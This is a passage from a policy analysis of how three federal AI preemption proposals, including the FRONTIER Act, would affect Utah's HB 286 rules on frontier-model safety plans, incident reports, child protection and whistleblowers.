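The sponsors' summaries mention no separate exception for laws protecting minors. Such laws would have survived if they applied generally or regulated the use or deployment of AI. This test is more favorable to HB 286 than the one in the White House framework, because a rule written specifically for AI companies could still survive.

Trahan's office described the protected state laws as those regulating activities "upon or after" deployment. Most of the child protection plan would probably have qualified, because it concerns how a company's chatbot treats minors once the chatbot is available to the public. Reports of child safety incidents would have been protected for the same reason. The summaries of child-safety assessments would have been more open to dispute, because the bill required companies to publish them before launch. Utah's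 best answer would have been that the duty arose only because the company was about to deploy the model in a public chatbot.

The draft would also have protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, with remedies much like HB 286's. But an employee who revealed that a company was ignoring its child protection plan would have been reporting a violation of Utah law, and would still have needed the state's protection. That protection probably would have survived for reports about a deployed chatbot, but its survival would have been less certain for reports about catastrophic risk.

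#### The letter from 203 legislators

A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress on June 16 to reject the three-year preemption. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Seven signers were from Utah. One was Fiefia, as Broadband Breakfast noted, although he had not signed the March letter to Trump.

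The legislators warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court against state laws that the provision's sponsors had not meant to preempt. The disputes over HB 286's assessment summaries show how that could happen. A company could challenge the one duty that applied before launch, and would not need to prove that the child-safety law as a whole was mainly about development.

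They also objected that the draft would stop states from regulating models trained on child abuse material. A general ban on possessing such material would have remained, but the draft would have blocked state rules on what developers may put in their training data, because those rules regulate development. This would have weakened child safety, though it would not have affected HB 286, which had no rules on training data.

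The draft included a detailed federal framework for catastrophic risk to replace state laws like SB 53. Their complaint that it would override state rules on development without a federal framework to replace them was therefore wrong about those laws, but it was fairer about other subjects. For example, voluntary federal standards would have partly replaced California's duty to watermark AI-made images.

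Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the AI safety group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that states had already done far more on child safety than the draft would. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labor.

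### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in their next version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced in July with the same four colleagues. It would block specific kinds of duties rather than state laws on AI development in general, and it would expressly exempt laws protecting minors.

#### What states could no longer require

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three "covered subject areas":

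- Transparency. This means disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including its test results.
- Outside audits and verification of the same work.
- Incident reporting. This means a developer's reports to a government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

Under section 9(b), no state could impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. The bill doesn't define "new". California might argue that the duties it already imposes are not new, but the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the laws the provision targets. Utah couldn't make that argument for a successor to HB 286, which would be new under any definition.

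The requirements for a public safety plan, published assessments of catastrophic risk, and reports of critical safety incidents would therefore be preempted. The requirement for summaries of risks from in-house models would probably be preempted too, because those summaries are disclosures to the state about catastrophic risk.

Federal duties would replace most of these, and some would be stricter. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while HB 286 allowed 15 days. The developer would also have to pay for an independent audit every year, which HB 286 did not require. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop using or releasing a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power Utah would not have had.

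The federal plan requirement would cover a somewhat different set of companies than HB 286. It would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. For companies that had trained a frontier model, HB 286 set only a revenue threshold. Such a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would have needed a plan in Utah but would not need a federal one. It would still have to file federal incident reports and publish a report with each new model.

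#### The exception for minors

Section 9(c) is the savings clause. Among other things, it preserves state laws and other requirements "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms arising from the use of AI. The examples include age verification, parental controls and content that promotes self-harm.

HB 286's requirements for a child protection plan and for summaries of child-safety assessments would survive even without this exception. The transparency preemption covers only catastrophic risks, and a chatbot that harms one child does not create a catastrophic risk.

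Child safety incident reports do need the exception. The part of the bill on incident reporting covers safety incidents involving an AI model and a "material failure of a safety mitigation", and it does not clearly limit either to catastrophes. In the earlier example of the 15-year-old in Provo, a court could easily call the chatbot's behavior a failed safety mitigation. The exception would let Utah make the developer report it, which the state might otherwise be unable to do.

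If Utah wrote the same rule for a 19-year-old, the exception would not help the state. Utah might argue that the section covers only catastrophic harm, as its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", suggests, but the company would have a good counterargument. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warned that drafting flaws could extend the preemption from catastrophic risk to the safety of patients and consumers.

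HB 286 covered both child protection and public safety, so a company might argue that it was a general transparency act and did not relate "specifically" to minors, as the exception requires. The better reading is that each duty counts separately, because the exception covers "other requirements" as well as laws. Section 9(b) likewise blocks obligations in certain areas, not whole statutes. HB 286's severability clause would also have kept the child protection plan in force if the public safety plan had been blocked.

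The exception for laws protecting minors gives states more room than the adjacent exception for laws on the use and deployment of AI, which does not let a state impose duties on developers concerning the development, testing or release of models. The exception for minors has no such condition, so Utah could probably require a company to assess a model's risks to children before release. Carson feared that the White House framework would forbid this sort of rule.

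#### Whistleblowers and penalties

HB 286's whistleblower protections would probably survive. The three subject areas cover what a developer discloses, how outsiders check its work and what it reports to a government, not how a company treats an employee who reports a danger. ARI found no avenue for whistleblowers in the FRONTIER Act, so the state protections would also be more useful than under the June draft.

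HB 286's whistleblower protections would cover somewhat less in practice. An employee could no longer report a violation of the public safety plan to Utah's AI office, because state law would not require one. But HB 286 also protected reports of a specific and substantial threat to public safety, and that protection does not depend on the plan.

HB 286's penalties would still apply to the duties that survive. Utah could use the law to fine a company for ignoring its child protection plan, but not for ignoring a plan on catastrophic risk. To seek penalties over a catastrophic risk plan, the state's attorney general would have to opt in to the federal system and sue under federal law, which would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If the US attorney general sued over the same violation, Utah's case would have to wait.

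The table gives the most likely result for each main part of HB 286.

| Part of HB 286 | White House framework | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Falls, with no similar federal plan | Mostly falls for three years; federal plan instead | Falls with no end date; federal plan instead |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Probably fall | Mostly fall for three years; federal reports instead | Fall; federal reports instead |
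| Child protection plan | Depends on "undue burdens" | Probably survives | Survives |
| Child-safety summaries before release | At risk as a rule on development | Disputed | Survive |
| Reports of child safety incidents | Depend on "undue burdens" | Probably survive | Survive because of the exception for minors |
| Whistleblower protection | Unclear | Probably survives for children's chatbots; doubtful for catastrophic risk | Probably survives |

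The public safety plan would fare badly under all three proposals, but whether the child protection plan survives depends on how each exception is worded. The White House's test is whether a law applies generally, and a plan required only of AI companies fails it. The June draft's test is whether a law regulates development or deployment. The child protection plan mostly passes, but each duty that applies before launch could be challenged. The plan is safest under the FRONTIER Act, where the test is what kind of harm a law addresses.

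Fiefia would give the child-safety rules a better chance of surviving any of these proposals by putting them in a separate bill. The rules would still be AI-specific, so this would not solve the problem with the White House framework, but companies could no longer argue that the bill was really about frontier models.

#### Reactions to the narrower preemption

Some groups that want AI safety laws were fairly positive about the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which had helped pay for the January poll on HB 286, called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft. Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, praised the bill's narrower preemption and auditing rules but wanted further changes, according to Capitol Releases.

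Carson credited the sponsors with addressing some concerns but objected that the preemption would have no end date, whereas the June draft's would have lapsed after three years. Carson also objected that it would take effect immediately, while the system of outside verification would take years to build.

The bill's deadlines support his point. Developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal plans, and the verification duty would begin a year after the government licensed the first organization able to do the work. If Utah already had a law like HB 286, companies could stop following its public safety plan on the first day and have no federal plan to follow for a year. The child protection plan would have no such gap. The sponsors could fix the public safety gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties began.

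### The November change

Trahan released a new section-by-section summary on November 19. The version it describes would let more protective state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reported. The federal rules would be a floor, which states may exceed, instead of a ceiling. In June, Carson had complained that the earlier draft turned state protections from a floor into a ceiling.

Much of HB 286's public safety plan would gain little from this change, because the federal rules in the July text are already as strict or stricter. A state deadline of 15 days for incident reports, for example, is not more protective than a federal one of 72 hours. Utah's rules would matter mainly where they went further:

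- HB 286 required a public safety plan from some companies that spend too little on AI to need a federal one.
- It banned misleading statements and omissions about catastrophic risk generally. The July text forbids only knowingly false or misleading statements in a developer's reports on its models.
- It raised the maximum penalty to $3 million for each later violation. Whether that is more protective than $1 million a day is debatable, since the daily penalty can quickly become much larger.

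A court would also have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual duties. If it compared whole laws, a federal act with audits and emergency orders might preempt HB 286, even though parts of HB 286 were stricter. Those parts would survive if the court compared individual duties, a method that fits a federal floor better because a floor is meant to let states add protections.

The change matters less for the child-safety provisions, since most of them were safe under the July text. It could help with rules that cover adults, such as a duty to report that a chatbot had encouraged a 19-year-old to attempt suicide, because that duty would no longer depend on an exception for minors.

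### Where the proposals stand

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

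Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who helped remove the 2025 moratorium, has proposed a competing frontier AI framework. Londono (2026) reviewed it in October in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if it were a "unifying, preemptive statute". A federal floor would not meet his condition, because each state could still add rules. Supporters of state laws want the opposite, so moving the FRONTIER Act toward a floor may win some votes and lose others.

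The FRONTIER Act will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the newly elected Congress. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, so it should depend less than most bills on which party controls the House. But the new committee chairs will decide whether to take it up, and the sponsors may change the wording on state laws again.

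Utah's legislature convenes on January 19, so Fiefia could introduce a new bill before Congress acts. If the bill became law, Utah could enforce all of it until Congress passed a preemption statute or a court blocked enforcement.

Broadband Breakfast asked whether a federal floor would shield a bill like HB 286 from the kind of opposition it met in 2026. It would not, because neither a savings clause nor the carve-out stops White House officials from lobbying against a bill. The FRONTIER Act's exception for minors could still weaken their case, since they could no longer tell legislators that Congress wanted the subject left to the federal government.
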